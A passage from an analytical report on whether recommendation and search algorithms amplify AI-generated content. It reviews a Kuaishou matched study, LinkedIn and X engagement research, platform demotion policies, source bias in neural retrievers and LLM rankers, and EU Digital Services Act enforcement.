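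For the main comparison, the team followed videos uploaded in April and May 2025 for 31 days. It paired each AI video with a human-made one uploaded on the same date by a creator in the same city and category. The two creators also needed similar follower counts and similar uploads, views and watch time over the previous 14 and 60 days. Before matching, creators of the AI videos averaged about a quarter as many followers as creators of the human-made ones.

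The team used separate sets of matched pairs to compare how people watched the videos and how creators fared.

| Outcome | Matched pairs | AI compared with human-made |
|---|---|---|
| Showings in 31 days | 178,854 | 59 fewer (median difference) |
| Days to reach 90% of those showings | 178,854 | 2 fewer |
| Showings watched for at least 7 seconds, or to the end if shorter | 47,288 | 7.6 points lower |
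| Showings watched to the end | 47,288 | 2.7 points lower |
| Videos uploaded per creator | 2,497 | 4 more |
| Total views per creator | 2,497 | no meaningful difference |

A gap of 59 showings is substantial because most videos on the platform get few showings. A supplementary regression on a logarithmic scale has a coefficient of −1.79, which means that ordinary AI videos got about a sixth as many showings as their matches, an origin ratio of roughly 0.17 (e^−1.79 ≈ 0.17). A human-made video with 70 showings and an AI video with 11 would fit both results. A logarithmic scale gives little weight to the few videos with millions of showings, so the AI share of all impressions could be much higher than this ratio implies.

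The creators' results look very different. People who took up the AI tool in late March 2025 uploaded more videos over the next two months than similar creators who didn't, but got about the same total views. Similar totals don't mean their AI videos did as well as other people's filmed ones, because these creators also kept making human-made videos, which brought in a substantial part of their views.

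### Why AI videos got fewer showings

The matching makes the creators comparable but leaves differences between their videos. The AI videos averaged 21 seconds and the human-made ones 41. The medians were closer, at 20 and 26 seconds, so much of the gap in averages comes from a minority of long human-made videos. If the ranking rewards seconds watched, shorter videos are at a disadvantage regardless of how people feel about AI. The AI and human-made videos could also differ in subject, sound, editing and how good the food looked.

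Shi and colleagues estimate that, to explain away the gap in showings, an unmeasured factor would need to account for about 32% of the remaining variation in both showings and whether a video was AI-generated. The strongest factor they measured accounted for well under 1% of either, so they conclude that the gap is robust. That comparison is less reassuring than it seems, because matching had already made the pairs nearly identical on the measured factors, so those factors could explain hardly anything. The measured factors also describe only creators or dates, and video quality could plausibly matter far more than a creator's city.

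The result also covers only the AI videos the team could match, about 22% of the 800,000 in its sample. The creators of the matched AI videos had three times as many followers as the creator of a typical AI video, and had uploaded about 20 videos a day. The gap could be larger or smaller for someone who posts one AI video a week.

The most obvious explanation for the gap is that people watched the AI videos less. The completion result is stronger than it looks, because the AI videos were shorter and so easier to finish, yet viewers finished fewer of them. But it comes from an unusual group of viewers. The study also matched viewers, and those in the matched data had watched only about 15 minutes of video in the previous two weeks. In the unmatched data, people shown an AI video had watched about three hours of AI video in that time, compared with less than one hour for people shown a human-made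 video. The ranking was evidently already sending AI videos to people who watch them, and the matched comparison leaves out most of those people.

A difference of 7.6 points in viewing could produce a sixfold difference in showings. In Narayanan's simulation, a 20% cut in the chance of seeing a post reduced its reach tenfold. A ranking that ignored how videos were made and showed people less of what viewers skipped could therefore give AI videos far less exposure. Shi and colleagues describe the lower exposure as in line with viewers' preferences.

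The platform could check this by also matching the pairs on how viewers responded to the first 50 showings, then comparing how many showings each video got afterwards. Many AI videos may never get 50 showings, so the test would cover only the more successful ones.

### What happened as AI uploads grew

The team had records for about 118 million videos over the full year. In the days after AI uploads rose, new AI videos typically got fewer showings. The team tested this link with Granger causality, which measures whether past changes in one series help predict another but does not show that one causes the other. The link was significant when the team looked back three or more days, but not one or two. Human-made videos showed no such pattern.

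When more AI videos were uploaded, a larger share of them also got ten views or fewer. If the team counted supply in individual videos, the coefficient implies that 10,000 extra AI uploads in a day would raise that share by about 1.4 percentage points, almost entirely by reducing the share with 101 to 1,000 views. The channel received very roughly 100,000 AI videos a day.

When AI uploads doubled, total views of new AI videos rose by an estimated 10% to 14%, depending on the kind of view, though the estimates are imprecise enough that the true rise could be zero. When human-made uploads doubled, their views rose by 42% to 64%. Since AI uploads grew much faster than the views they attracted, AI videos' exposure fell relative to what a random draw from uploads would give them.

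Shi and colleagues interpret this as the algorithm moderating a surge in AI video. That may be right, but a ranking algorithm with no rule about AI could produce the same pattern. Videos from one tool probably resemble one another, so they compete for the same viewers, and feeds that limit repetition would show each one less often. The later uploads may also have been worse. The team controlled for viewers' average response to AI videos, and exposure still fell as the relative supply of those videos rose. But that average doesn't measure how many near-copies each viewer had already seen.

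### Two rankings, one pool of videos

Only one of the study's results comes from comparing ranking designs. The general design uses everyone's responses, while the individual design uses the viewer's own. Both drew on the same pool of videos, and the share of AI-generated videos in the feed was about 2 percentage points higher under the individual design.

In the two weeks before, AI videos had made up about 9% of what the matched users played. If they made up a similar share of those users' feeds, the individual design raised that share from about 9% to 11%, an amplification ratio of around 1.2 relative to the general design. So the platform may have amplified AI videos even though it showed them a sixth as often as their human-made matches, depending on which of its own rankings serves as the baseline.

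The 2-point difference may be an underestimate. The team matched users partly on how much AI video they had watched over the previous 60 days. If users already had their respective designs during that period, the designs had affected how much they watched, and matching on that would have removed some of the difference the team wanted to measure.

### How many "human-made" videos were AI?

Creators can make a video with another AI tool and upload it without the platform's label. To see how common this was, Shi and colleagues ran a commercial detector on a small sample. It flagged 79 of 114 labelled videos (69.3%) and 82 of 339 unlabelled ones (24.2%). They take this as support for the labels, since the detector did not flag most of the unlabelled videos.

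The detector also missed three in ten of the videos known to be made with the platform's AI tool, so it probably missed some unlabelled AI videos too. If it never flags human-made videos and catches other tools' output as often as the platform's own, about 35% of the "human-made" group was AI-generated (24.2 ÷ 69.3). If it wrongly flags 10% of human-made videos, the estimate falls to about 24%. The group would contain no AI-generated videos only if the detector wrongly flagged about 24% of human-made ones.

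The effect on the result depends on how the unlabelled AI videos performed. Suppose the "human-made" group averaged 70 showings per video and 35% of it was AI. If those AI videos averaged 11 showings, like the labelled ones, the videos that were actually human-made averaged about 102, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. If the unlabelled AI videos averaged 150, perhaps because people who seek out better tools make better videos, the actual human-made videos averaged only about 27, and some AI videos were the most successful on the channel. The study is therefore best read as a comparison between one tool's videos and everything else.

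### Likes and retweets on LinkedIn and X

Researchers outside the platforms rarely have impression counts, so most studies of how AI content spreads use likes, comments or retweets instead. Their results often seem to contradict Kuaishou's. Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, scored 995,629 public LinkedIn posts from 0 to 1 with a detector that estimates how heavily AI was used to write or edit a text. Among posts by the same author, a post that scored 0.1 higher had 1.5% more reactions and comments.

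The effect is small. A quarter of the posts scored below 0.41 and a quarter above 0.59, and moving from the lower score to the higher would add less than 3%. The effect also nearly disappears after accounting for how the posts were written. AI-assisted posts were longer, contained fewer links and more often asked readers to comment or follow. Ten features of this kind together accounted for 92% of the association. Length alone accounted for 60%, and links alone for 34%.

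Those features could matter because of how readers respond or how LinkedIn ranks posts. Posts with links got 17% less engagement than the same author's posts without them. If LinkedIn's ranking demotes posts that link to other sites, AI-assisted posts would gain exposure by having fewer links, even if the ranking ignored AI use. If readers are less likely to comment on posts with links, the ranking may have had no part in it. Only impression counts could separate these explanations, and Wu and colleagues didn't have them. They also lacked follower counts for 63% of posts, though comparing posts by the same author largely deals with that.

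The sample may also lack the least successful posts. The data provider gathered posts that people in its database had published, commented on or reacted to, and the median post had 66 reactions. A study of Kuaishou's channel that started from videos people had liked would have missed most of the AI videos with ten views or fewer.

AI may increase an author's exposure mainly by increasing output, as on Kuaishou. Wu and colleagues split each LinkedIn author's posting period in half. Authors whose average AI score rose by at least 0.1 posted 10.7% more often in the second half and got 5.6% more engagement per post, or roughly 17% more in total. Authors whose score fell got 6.4% less engagement per post. These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because an author who decides to take LinkedIn more seriously might well start using AI and also write better posts.

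Chen and colleagues studied who spread AI-generated images and texts on X during three months of the 2024 US election campaign. Of the people who shared AI images, 10% accounted for 80% of the images. For AI texts, 3% of sharers accounted for 80%. The team defined "superspreaders" as the top 1% of accounts by a measure that combines how many AI posts they made with how often others retweeted them. Of the 128 image superspreaders, 83% paid for X Premium, which gives subscribers priority in replies and searches.

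AI images on X may therefore have had extra reach because the accounts posting them had a paid advantage, rather than because X's ranking favours AI content. The study can't settle this, since it selected accounts for being retweeted and had no comparison group of equally successful accounts that posted ordinary photographs.

Pangram, an AI-detection company, has come closer to measuring exposure. It asked users of its browser extension to share their results and analysed roughly a million posts, 404 Media reported in July 2026. The results give some evidence of what people saw, not just what others posted. But the analysis has no baseline, and people who install an AI detector may not have typical feeds.

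### Why reach per follower is not amplification

Researchers without a baseline sometimes divide an account's views or likes by its followers, reasoning that the algorithm must be helping an account that reaches far more people than follow it. Like Science Feedback's "misinformation premium", this measure doesn't compare the algorithm's ranking with another ranking. It also tends to make small accounts look amplified.

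Suppose a ranking shows every video to 1,000 strangers and to 10% of the account's followers. An account with 100 followers gets 1,010 showings per video, or 10.1 per follower. An account with 10,000 followers gets 2,000, or 0.2 per follower. The small account seems to do about fifty times better per follower, although the same rule applies to both and the large account gets more showings.

Comparing showings per follower would bias any study of AI content in which AI accounts are newer or smaller. On Kuaishou's channel, creators of AI videos had about a quarter as many followers as other creators, so AI videos could easily have had more showings per follower even with fewer showings per video. Follower counts also depend on past recommendations, and people can buy followers. The number of followers would be a reasonable baseline only on a platform that showed every post to all of an account's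 followers and to nobody else.

### Demotions as before-and-after tests

When a platform starts to demote AI content, its old ranking becomes a baseline for the new one. Other things change over the same weeks, so a researcher also needs items that the rule leaves alone:

effect of the demotion = (AI impressions after ÷ before) ÷ (human-made impressions after ÷ before)

If impressions of AI videos fall by 40% after a platform demotes them, while impressions of human-made videos fall by 10% because of a seasonal drop in August, the demotion cut AI impressions by an estimated one third (0.6 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.67). This slightly overstates the effect, because human-made videos take the places that AI videos lose. A ratio below 1 shows only that the demotion reduced AI impressions.

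LinkedIn has published the clearest result. In May 2026 it announced that it would stop recommending posts it identified as generic or AI-built, though the poster's connections and followers would still see them (Engadget, *LinkedIn doesn't want your AI slop anymore*). At the end of July it added a button for reporting posts that seem like AI slop, and users clicked it more than a million times in two weeks. In August its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, reported that views of content LinkedIn classifies as AI slop had fallen 40% in a few weeks (Rogelberg, 2026, *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button*).

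TechSpot notes that the figure covers only posts LinkedIn had already classified. If LinkedIn's classifier caught 80% of slop at first, but only 48% after writers learned to avoid telltale phrases, measured views of slop would fall by 40% even if people saw as much of it as before. New reports from users could also have made the classifier stricter. It would then count more posts, and the 40% would understate the real fall. LinkedIn could settle this by applying one fixed classifier to both periods.

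The category also differs from AI-generated content. LinkedIn's rule covers recycled "thought leadership" that a person may have written, and it exempts AI-assisted posts with original ideas. Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* describes a gradual rollout, so the "few weeks earlier" baseline was already partly under the new rules. LinkedIn is also removing a feature that edits posts with AI, which could reduce the supply of AI-assisted posts. The posts Wu and colleagues studied end in February 2026, so repeating their analysis on later posts would be a useful outside check on whether AI-assisted posts have lost their small advantage.

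Deezer began excluding AI-generated tracks from recommendations in January 2025. Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) reports about 90,000 such uploads a day, with their reported share of streams unchanged at 1% to 3%. Deezer's detector seems accurate enough for a good test of the exclusion's effect, since by the company's figures it misses about 2 AI tracks in 1,000 and wrongly flags fewer than 1 human-made track in 10,000. But the 1% to 3% range could hide a threefold rise, and Deezer has published no figure for the period before the exclusion because detection began at the same time. It could produce one by running the detector on tracks that people streamed in 2024.

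Fraud would complicate even that test. Most streams of AI tracks on Deezer are fraudulent, and bots that play a track on repeat don't depend on recommendations. Suppose AI tracks had 85 fraudulent and 75 genuine streams before the exclusion, and 85 fraudulent and 15 genuine streams afterwards. Genuine streams would have fallen by 80%, but total streams by only 37.5%.

**Spotify** used to state that responsible disclosure of AI was no reason to rank a track lower, according to *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*. In August 2026, Spotify said it would label AI-generated artists and exclude them from editorial and algorithmic recommendations, according to Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop*. This could make a better test than Deezer's, because musicians usually release the same track on several services. A researcher could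 compare an AI artist's streams on Spotify before and after August with streams of the same songs on a service that didn't change its recommendations. Anything that affected the songs' popularity equally on both services would cancel out.

Snap's rule for Spotlight also leaves a comparison group, because followers can still see wholly AI-generated videos. Followers' views could show how the videos would have done without the rule. The comparison would be most reliable in the first few weeks, because creators who no longer reach strangers will then gain fewer new followers, and their follower views will fall too. Snap has published no result for AI videos, only that the number of people posting to Spotlight has more than doubled in a year. That growth alone would lower the average video's exposure.

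**Instagram** demotes undisclosed AI content, not all AI content. In August 2026 it said it would demote AI-generated influencers whose accounts lack a clear label (Bell 2026, *Instagram will demote AI-generated influencers if they don't clearly label their account*). On 2 December it made all unlabelled realistic AI content ineligible for recommendation. Creators can restore a post's eligibility by adding a label or winning a review (Harrison Dupré 2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*). Cartoons and minor edits are exempt.

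Instagram also says that a label doesn't itself reduce a post's visibility (Sunnetci, 2026, *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*). Instagram can use the new rule to check that claim, because the same post can go from recommended to restricted and back again. But if AI videos on Instagram get most of their showings early, as those on Kuaishou did, a video that spends three days restricted may never recover, and the loss would wrongly be attributed to its label. Outsiders who count labelled posts will probably also see a jump in December, because creators now have a reason to label, even if people see less AI content than before.

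**YouTube** has acted mainly on the supply of AI-generated video. It changed its payment rules on "inauthentic content" in 2025, though *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* left open how much that would affect AI slop. In January 2026 it closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion lifetime views, according to Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content*. Removing a channel ends its videos' impressions but provides no evidence of how the ranking treats the videos that remain.

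Public view counts won't help outsiders measure later changes on YouTube either. Since 24 August 2026, YouTube has counted a view on a long video as soon as it starts playing, instead of after about 10 to 30 seconds of watching. If viewers abandon 50% of plays of AI videos and 30% of plays of filmed ones before the old threshold, 100 plays of each would have recorded 50 and 70 views under the old rule, and would record 100 each under the new one. The AI videos' views would seem to rise by 40% relative to the filmed ones, even if YouTube's recommendations hadn't changed.

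## Laboratory tests of whether ranking models prefer AI-made items

On the Chinese platform, differences in length, subject and quality could partly explain the gap in showings. With text, researchers can remove most such differences by having a language model rewrite a passage while keeping its meaning. In this paired-item method, the most controlled form of origin comparison, they put the original and the rewrite in one collection, run search queries against it, and see which version a ranking model places higher. When a model ranks AI-written passages above human-written ones that mean the same thing, researchers say that it "prefers" AI text and call the tendency source bias.

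### How a retrieval model scores text

Older search methods such as BM25 rank a passage by the words it shares with the query, and give rare words more weight. Most of these experiments test neural retrievers instead. A neural retriever converts the query into a list of numbers, called a vector, and does the same for every passage. Training adjusts the conversion until a query and a passage that answers it tend to get similar vectors. The model then multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results:

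score = (query₁ × passage₁) + (query₂ × passage₂) + …

Real vectors often have 768 numbers, and single numbers rarely have a plain meaning. As a simplified example, suppose a vector has only three numbers. The first two reflect the subject, and the third reflects how smoothly the text reads. If the query is (2, 1, 0.5), a human-written passage is (3, 1, 0) and its AI rewrite is (3, 1, 2), then the human-written passage scores 7 and the rewrite scores 8. The rewrite ranks higher even though both answer the query equally well.

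X also compares vectors to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow, so this kind of bias could affect which posts become candidates for a feed.

### The first reports of source bias

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "source bias" in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They took 5,183 scientific abstracts and 109,739 Wikipedia passages from existing test collections, which already recorded which passages answered which queries. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, rewrote all of these texts, and ChatGPT also rewrote the abstracts. Neither model saw the queries, so the rewrites could not be tailored to match them.

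The method works only if the rewrites mean the same as the originals. Annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was the rewrite. They judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 pairs of abstracts and 49 of the 50 Wikipedia pairs, and found no difference in quality in 86% of the abstract pairs and 90% of the Wikipedia pairs. The annotators were the researchers and their colleagues, which weakens this evidence, but the retrievers also performed about equally well on collections of only originals and collections of only rewrites.

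To measure the bias, the team calculated how well each retriever did at finding the human-written passages and at finding the AI-written ones in the mixed collection, and compared the two results:

relative Δ = (human result − AI result) ÷ (average of the two) × 100%

A negative relative Δ means that the AI versions ranked higher. When only first place counts, the score for each kind of text is the percentage of queries for which a relevant passage of that kind ranked first. A retriever called ANCE ranked a relevant human-written abstract first for 15.3% of queries and a relevant AI rewrite first for 24.7%. The difference of −9.4 points, divided by the average of 20%, gives a relative Δ of −47%. The origin ratio, 24.7 divided by 15.3, is about 1.6 and is easier to interpret. There were only 300 queries, so these percentages correspond to 46 queries for the human-written abstracts and 74 for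 the rewrites.

The figure depends heavily on how many places the researcher counts. Over the first five places, ANCE's relative Δ was only −14.2%. For example, if a rewrite ranks first and its original second, counting only first place gives the original no credit and a relative Δ of −200% for that query. When the first five places count, the original gets 63% of full credit for ranking second, and relative Δ is −45%. The five-place figure seems closer to the experience of someone who scrolls through dozens of posts.

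All four neural retrievers put the rewrites first more often than the originals in both collections. BM25 tended to favor the originals, with a relative Δ of +23.9% on the abstracts, perhaps because people also wrote the queries and chose similar words. Against ChatGPT's rewrites, BM25 showed no difference at first place. The gap in favor of the rewrites was largest for re-rankers, slower models that reorder the results of an initial search. One of them, monoT5, put a relevant rewrite first for 39.7% of queries and a relevant original first for 19.7%.

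*Cocktail* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a larger benchmark from an overlapping team, covers 16 datasets and found an average relative Δ of −29.7% for ten neural models and +22.0% for BM25. These correspond to origin ratios of roughly 1.35 and 0.8. BM25's results ranged from −29.5% on one dataset to +108.7% on another, and *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) also describes the preferences of keyword methods as varying. Among the neural models, the more accurate ones tended to be more biased, with a correlation of −0.77 between accuracy and relative Δ. If that pattern held generally, making a search engine more accurate would also tilt it towards AI text.

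### Do models treat predictable text as relevant?

A language model writes by picking likely words, so its text is easier to predict than a person's. Predictability is usually measured by perplexity. A text has a perplexity of 10 if a model is, on average, as unsure of each word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Neural retrievers usually begin as language models trained to guess missing words. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that retrievers keep some of what they learned from that task and give predictable text higher relevance scores.

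One experiment had Llama 2 rewrite passages at several temperatures, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. At lower temperatures the rewrites were more predictable, and ANCE scored them higher. The correlation between perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, and score was below −0.8 in all three datasets. This is good evidence that predictability itself affected the scores, because Llama 2 wrote all the rewrites and they kept the same meaning.

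Wang and colleagues also used two-stage regression, a statistical method, to estimate the causal effect of perplexity for six retrievers on three datasets. The effect was negative and statistically significant in 10 of the 18 cases. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because the only variation in perplexity the method uses comes from whether a human or an AI wrote the passage. The estimate is therefore the gap in scores between human and AI text divided by the gap in perplexity. If AI rewrites score higher because they are shorter or better organised, that will also appear as an effect of perplexity.

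Wang and colleagues describe source bias as inherent in retrievers built from language models. On this view, the models learned to score predictable text higher before AI text was common, and nobody noticed because the collections contained only human writing.

### Images and video

Xu, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Invisible Relevance Bias*, found that models matching images to text queries also rank AI-generated images higher, and Gao and colleagues reported a similar preference for AI-generated videos in 2025. These results matter more than the text results for a feed such as TikTok's. But comparable pairs are harder to make, because two pictures of the same scene can differ in lighting, framing and other details that affect how well they match a query. A gap in rank between a photograph and its generated counterpart is therefore weaker evidence of a bias toward AI-made items than a gap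 between a passage and its rewrite.

### The preference depends on training

ANCE and the other three retrievers in the 2023 study shared a design, and all had been trained on MS MARCO, a large public collection of search queries with the passages that answer them. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (February 2026) tested whether the bias came from this training. They reproduced the 2023 results, then ran the same test on retrievers that had learned only from unlabelled text.

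The clearest case is Contriever, one of the original four. The table lists its relative Δ at first place after different kinds of training. A positive figure means it ranked human-written passages higher.

| Contriever's training | Scientific abstracts | Wikipedia passages |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | +19.9% | +17.7% |
| Then MS MARCO | −25.5% | −22.6% |
| Or then human-written passages from the same collection | −16.5% | +96.4% |
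| Or then AI rewrites of those passages | −57.1% | −49.7% |

The same model could strongly favour either kind of text, depending on its training examples. Other retrievers without MS MARCO training also gave mixed results. E5, for example, had a relative Δ of −117.2% on the abstracts and +51.0% on the Wikipedia passages.

These figures also allow a comparison of rankings before and after the MS MARCO training, because the collection stays the same while the model changes. Contriever put a relevant AI rewrite first for 22.7% of queries about the abstracts before the training and for 31.0% afterwards. If first places are used as a proxy for impressions, the training amplified the AI versions by a factor of 1.37 relative to the earlier model. On the Wikipedia passages, the factor was 1.66. Human-written Wikipedia passages also ranked first more often, by a factor of 1.10, because the trained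 model found relevant passages more often.

Xion and Nejdl slightly overstate their results when they conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI text. After the training, AI versions took first place more often than human ones in seven of eight tests. But in three of the eight, the model had favoured AI text even more strongly before, so the training moved it towards human text. Some of the larger percentages also rest on very few queries. The relative Δ of −75.9% for the retriever AugTriever means that, out of 300 queries, it put a relevant rewrite first 20 times and a relevant original first 9 times. The training had made this model much worse at finding relevant text.

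The 2023 measurements are still valid, but they support only the claim that neural retrievers with a particular kind of training prefer AI text. The preference can't be inherent to neural retrievers, since Contriever originally favoured human text. The finding still matters in practice because MS MARCO is the standard training set for such retrievers.

Xion and Nejdl also doubt the perplexity explanation. For each pair, they checked whether a retriever gave the higher score to the version that was more predictable to it. This happened about half the time, as expected by chance, and only 42.2% of the time for Contriever on the abstracts. To measure predictability, they attached the word-guessing part of an older language model to each retriever, and that part may work poorly on a retriever whose internal representations have changed in training. The test is therefore evidence against the explanation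 but doesn't disprove it.

*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, April 2026) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. The study tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five trained mainly on passages labelled as relevant favoured AI text on every dataset, and 61 of those 70 results were statistically significant. The other eight retrievers gave mixed results. In MS MARCO, the passages labelled as relevant are more predictable than the rest and use slightly more specific words. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same ways. A model that learns to recognise relevant passages partly by these traits will then score AI text higher for having them.

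Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing the irrelevant training examples from passages that were relevant to other queries, and so were equally polished. This removed most of the bias. AI passages' share of the top five places, weighted toward higher places, fell from about 55% to about 51%. The retriever also became less accurate. Predictability alone explains very little, since its correlation with retrieval scores was only about −0.02 to −0.03 across 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Huang and colleagues call the usual training a plausible contributor to the bias rather than the only cause.

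They also found that the vectors of AI rewrites differ from those of their originals in a fairly consistent direction. In the simplified example above, that direction is the third number. Setting it to zero in both passages would give each a score of 7. The equivalent change to real vectors cut ANCE's bias by 90% on average over five datasets, and that of four other retrievers by 33% to 52%. A search company could do this without retraining its model.

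### Language models as rankers

Companies have also begun to use large language models, the kind behind chatbots, to choose what people see. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) notes that X has moved its ranking to Grok, and that Bluesky has launched Attie, which uses Anthropic's Claude to build a feed from a user's description. If these models favour AI-written text, AI posts could gain exposure regardless of what readers think of them.

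Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models prefer AI-written text, using a method that economists use to study discrimination in hiring. They gathered human-written texts about 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films, and had five language models write their own versions. Each model then chose between a human-written and an AI-written text about the same item. The product prompt asked which of the two a client should buy, without mentioning authorship. The models chose the product descriptions by OpenAI's GPT-4 between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

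A model might pick AI text simply because it is better, so this result depends on comparing the model's choices with people's. The evidence is weaker for scientific abstracts because people also favored the AI versions. In an early version of *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 picked its own abstracts 77% of the time, and human judges picked them 60% of the time. The judges were a small group of research assistants.

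A model's bias towards one position can make its preference between two texts look weaker than it is. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed the data and found that in the median run, the order of the two texts decided 40% of the choices. Every pair appeared in both orders, so choices made by position favour the AI text half the time and pull the result towards 50%. For example, a model that picks by position in 40% of pairs and picks the AI text in 90% of the others will choose AI text 74% of the time overall (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 90%).

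Żatuchin also tested whether each of the five models favours its own writing over the others'. The average advantage was 1.9 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6), so the models' preferences were largely similar. If that holds for feeds, a spammer could write in one AI style and benefit on every platform that ranks with a language model.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, reached a different result for job applications, finding that models prefer résumés they wrote themselves to those by people or other models. The abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), puts this bias at 68% to 88% after controlling for quality. The two findings may be compatible, because Laurito and colleagues only had models choose between AI and human text, not between texts by two models.

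*Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* found that models that answer questions from a set of sources can be more likely to cite sources labelled as human-written. A ranker that reads AI labels might therefore suppress labelled AI posts while favouring unlabelled AI posts for their style, which would reward people who hide their use of AI.

Pagan and colleagues tested models under conditions closer to those of a feed. In each of 5,400 trials, they gave a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google 100 real posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. The models saw only the text, without likes or authors' names. They generally favoured more polarised posts, even when the prompt only said to rank them. They also tended to favour posts with longer words, which might help AI-written posts if their vocabulary is more formal, but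 the experiment didn't compare AI-written posts with human-written ones.

A laboratory test could easily rank 100 posts at a time and replace a random half of them with AI rewrites in each trial, so that every post appeared sometimes in its original form and sometimes rewritten. Each post would then compete with 99 others instead of with its own rewrite or original. This matters because a small advantage is often enough to decide between two nearly identical texts. Suppose AI style adds one point to a post's score. If the scores of a post and its rewrite otherwise differ with a standard deviation of one point, the AI version wins 84% of the time. If the scores of unrelated posts differ with a standard deviation of ten points, an AI-written post beats a human-written one only 54% of the time. Comparing posts with their own rewrites is good for detecting a bias, but it exaggerates how much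 the bias would affect a ranking of unrelated posts.

### What happens in a real feed

A retrieval score may help decide which posts become candidates for a feed, but predicted likes and watch time then determine their order. Suppose an AI post is 1.35 times as likely as a similar human-written one to become a candidate, but viewers skip it, so the next stage shows it a quarter as often as a human-written candidate. Its origin ratio is about 0.34 (1.35 × 0.25). A real source bias can therefore exist in a feed that, like the Chinese platform's, gives AI items much less exposure.

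The training results make it still harder to predict what a platform's own model does, because that model learns from clicks and viewing rather than from MS MARCO. It may learn to reward the even polish of AI text if the platform's most popular posts have it, or to penalize it if people respond more to blurry photos and typing errors. Knowing that "Grok ranks the feed" isn't enough to predict whether X's model favors AI text, because X's published code describes a model that predicts users' actions rather than one that reads two texts and picks the better one.

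The rewrites also differ from most AI content that people complain about. Dai and colleagues observed in 2023 that their models mostly changed some of the vocabulary and left the content alone. A rewritten abstract keeps the facts that a scientist supplied, while a mass-produced post may contain invented facts or have no human original. Such posts might rank lower in search than a careful rewrite, but they might also rank higher. The experiments deliberately kept the queries from the models that wrote the text, whereas someone who makes AI content for money can look up what people are searching for and have a model write exactly that.

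## Which designs could support enforcement

Evidence that neural search models often rank AI rewrites above human originals gives a regulator good reason to question a platform about its own models, but not a case against it. To win a case, the regulator must identify a legal duty and show that the platform breached it. If the duty concerns effects on users, the regulator must usually also show that the ranking contributed to those effects. Neither EU law nor US federal law forbids platforms from amplifying AI-generated content as such, so an amplification ratio matters in court only when another rule makes it relevant.

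Courts also differ in how sure they need to be. In most US civil cases, a claim succeeds if it is more likely true than not. In the EU, the European Commission must prove the breach, and the courts give the company the benefit of the doubt. A statistically significant result doesn't automatically meet either standard. Suppose a regulator tests 100 ranking features, of which 10 break a rule. A test that catches 80% of breaches and wrongly flags 5% of compliant features will flag, on average, 8 features that break the rule and 4.5 compliant ones. A flagged feature then has about a 64% chance of breaking the rule, which is more likely than not but leaves plenty of doubt. If the regulator tests enough extra users to cut the false alarm rate to 1% and still catch 80% of breaches, that chance rises to about 90%.

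### Duties under the Digital Services Act

The EU regulates large platforms mainly through the *Digital Services Act* (DSA; European Parliament and Council, 2022). Its strictest duties apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Under Article 34, these platforms must assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including the influence of their recommender systems. The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, minors and mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks a platform finds. These can include testing and adapting recommender systems, and marking deepfakes that people could mistake for real footage.

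AI-generated content is not a systemic risk in itself, so a regulator can't build a case only on the fact that a fifth of a feed is AI-generated. It would have to connect specific content, such as fabricated videos of a candidate before an election or invented doctors who sell fake cures, to one of the listed harms. That would be hard to do for a story about a cat who leaves her poor partner.

Article 38 requires each very large platform to offer at least one version of its recommendations that doesn't use profiling, meaning automated analysis of the user's personal data. This gives auditors a second feed on each platform, which users have a legal right to choose. The second feed need not be chronological. TikTok's version shows videos that are popular locally and worldwide, so dividing the AI share of the For You feed by the AI share of that feed would compare personalised ranking with popularity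 ranking.

Other articles deal with evidence. Under Article 40, platforms must give the Commission data and explain how their algorithms work, and approved researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. Article 69 allows inspections. Under Article 72, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4*, the Commission can order a platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. Platforms must also keep the supporting documents for each risk assessment for at least three years.

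These powers are wider than any that outside researchers have. Researchers have also had more trouble getting access, and in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok was failing to give them adequate access even to public data.

### The Commission's cases in 2026

In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, 2026). The Commission thought that TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night, and that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss.

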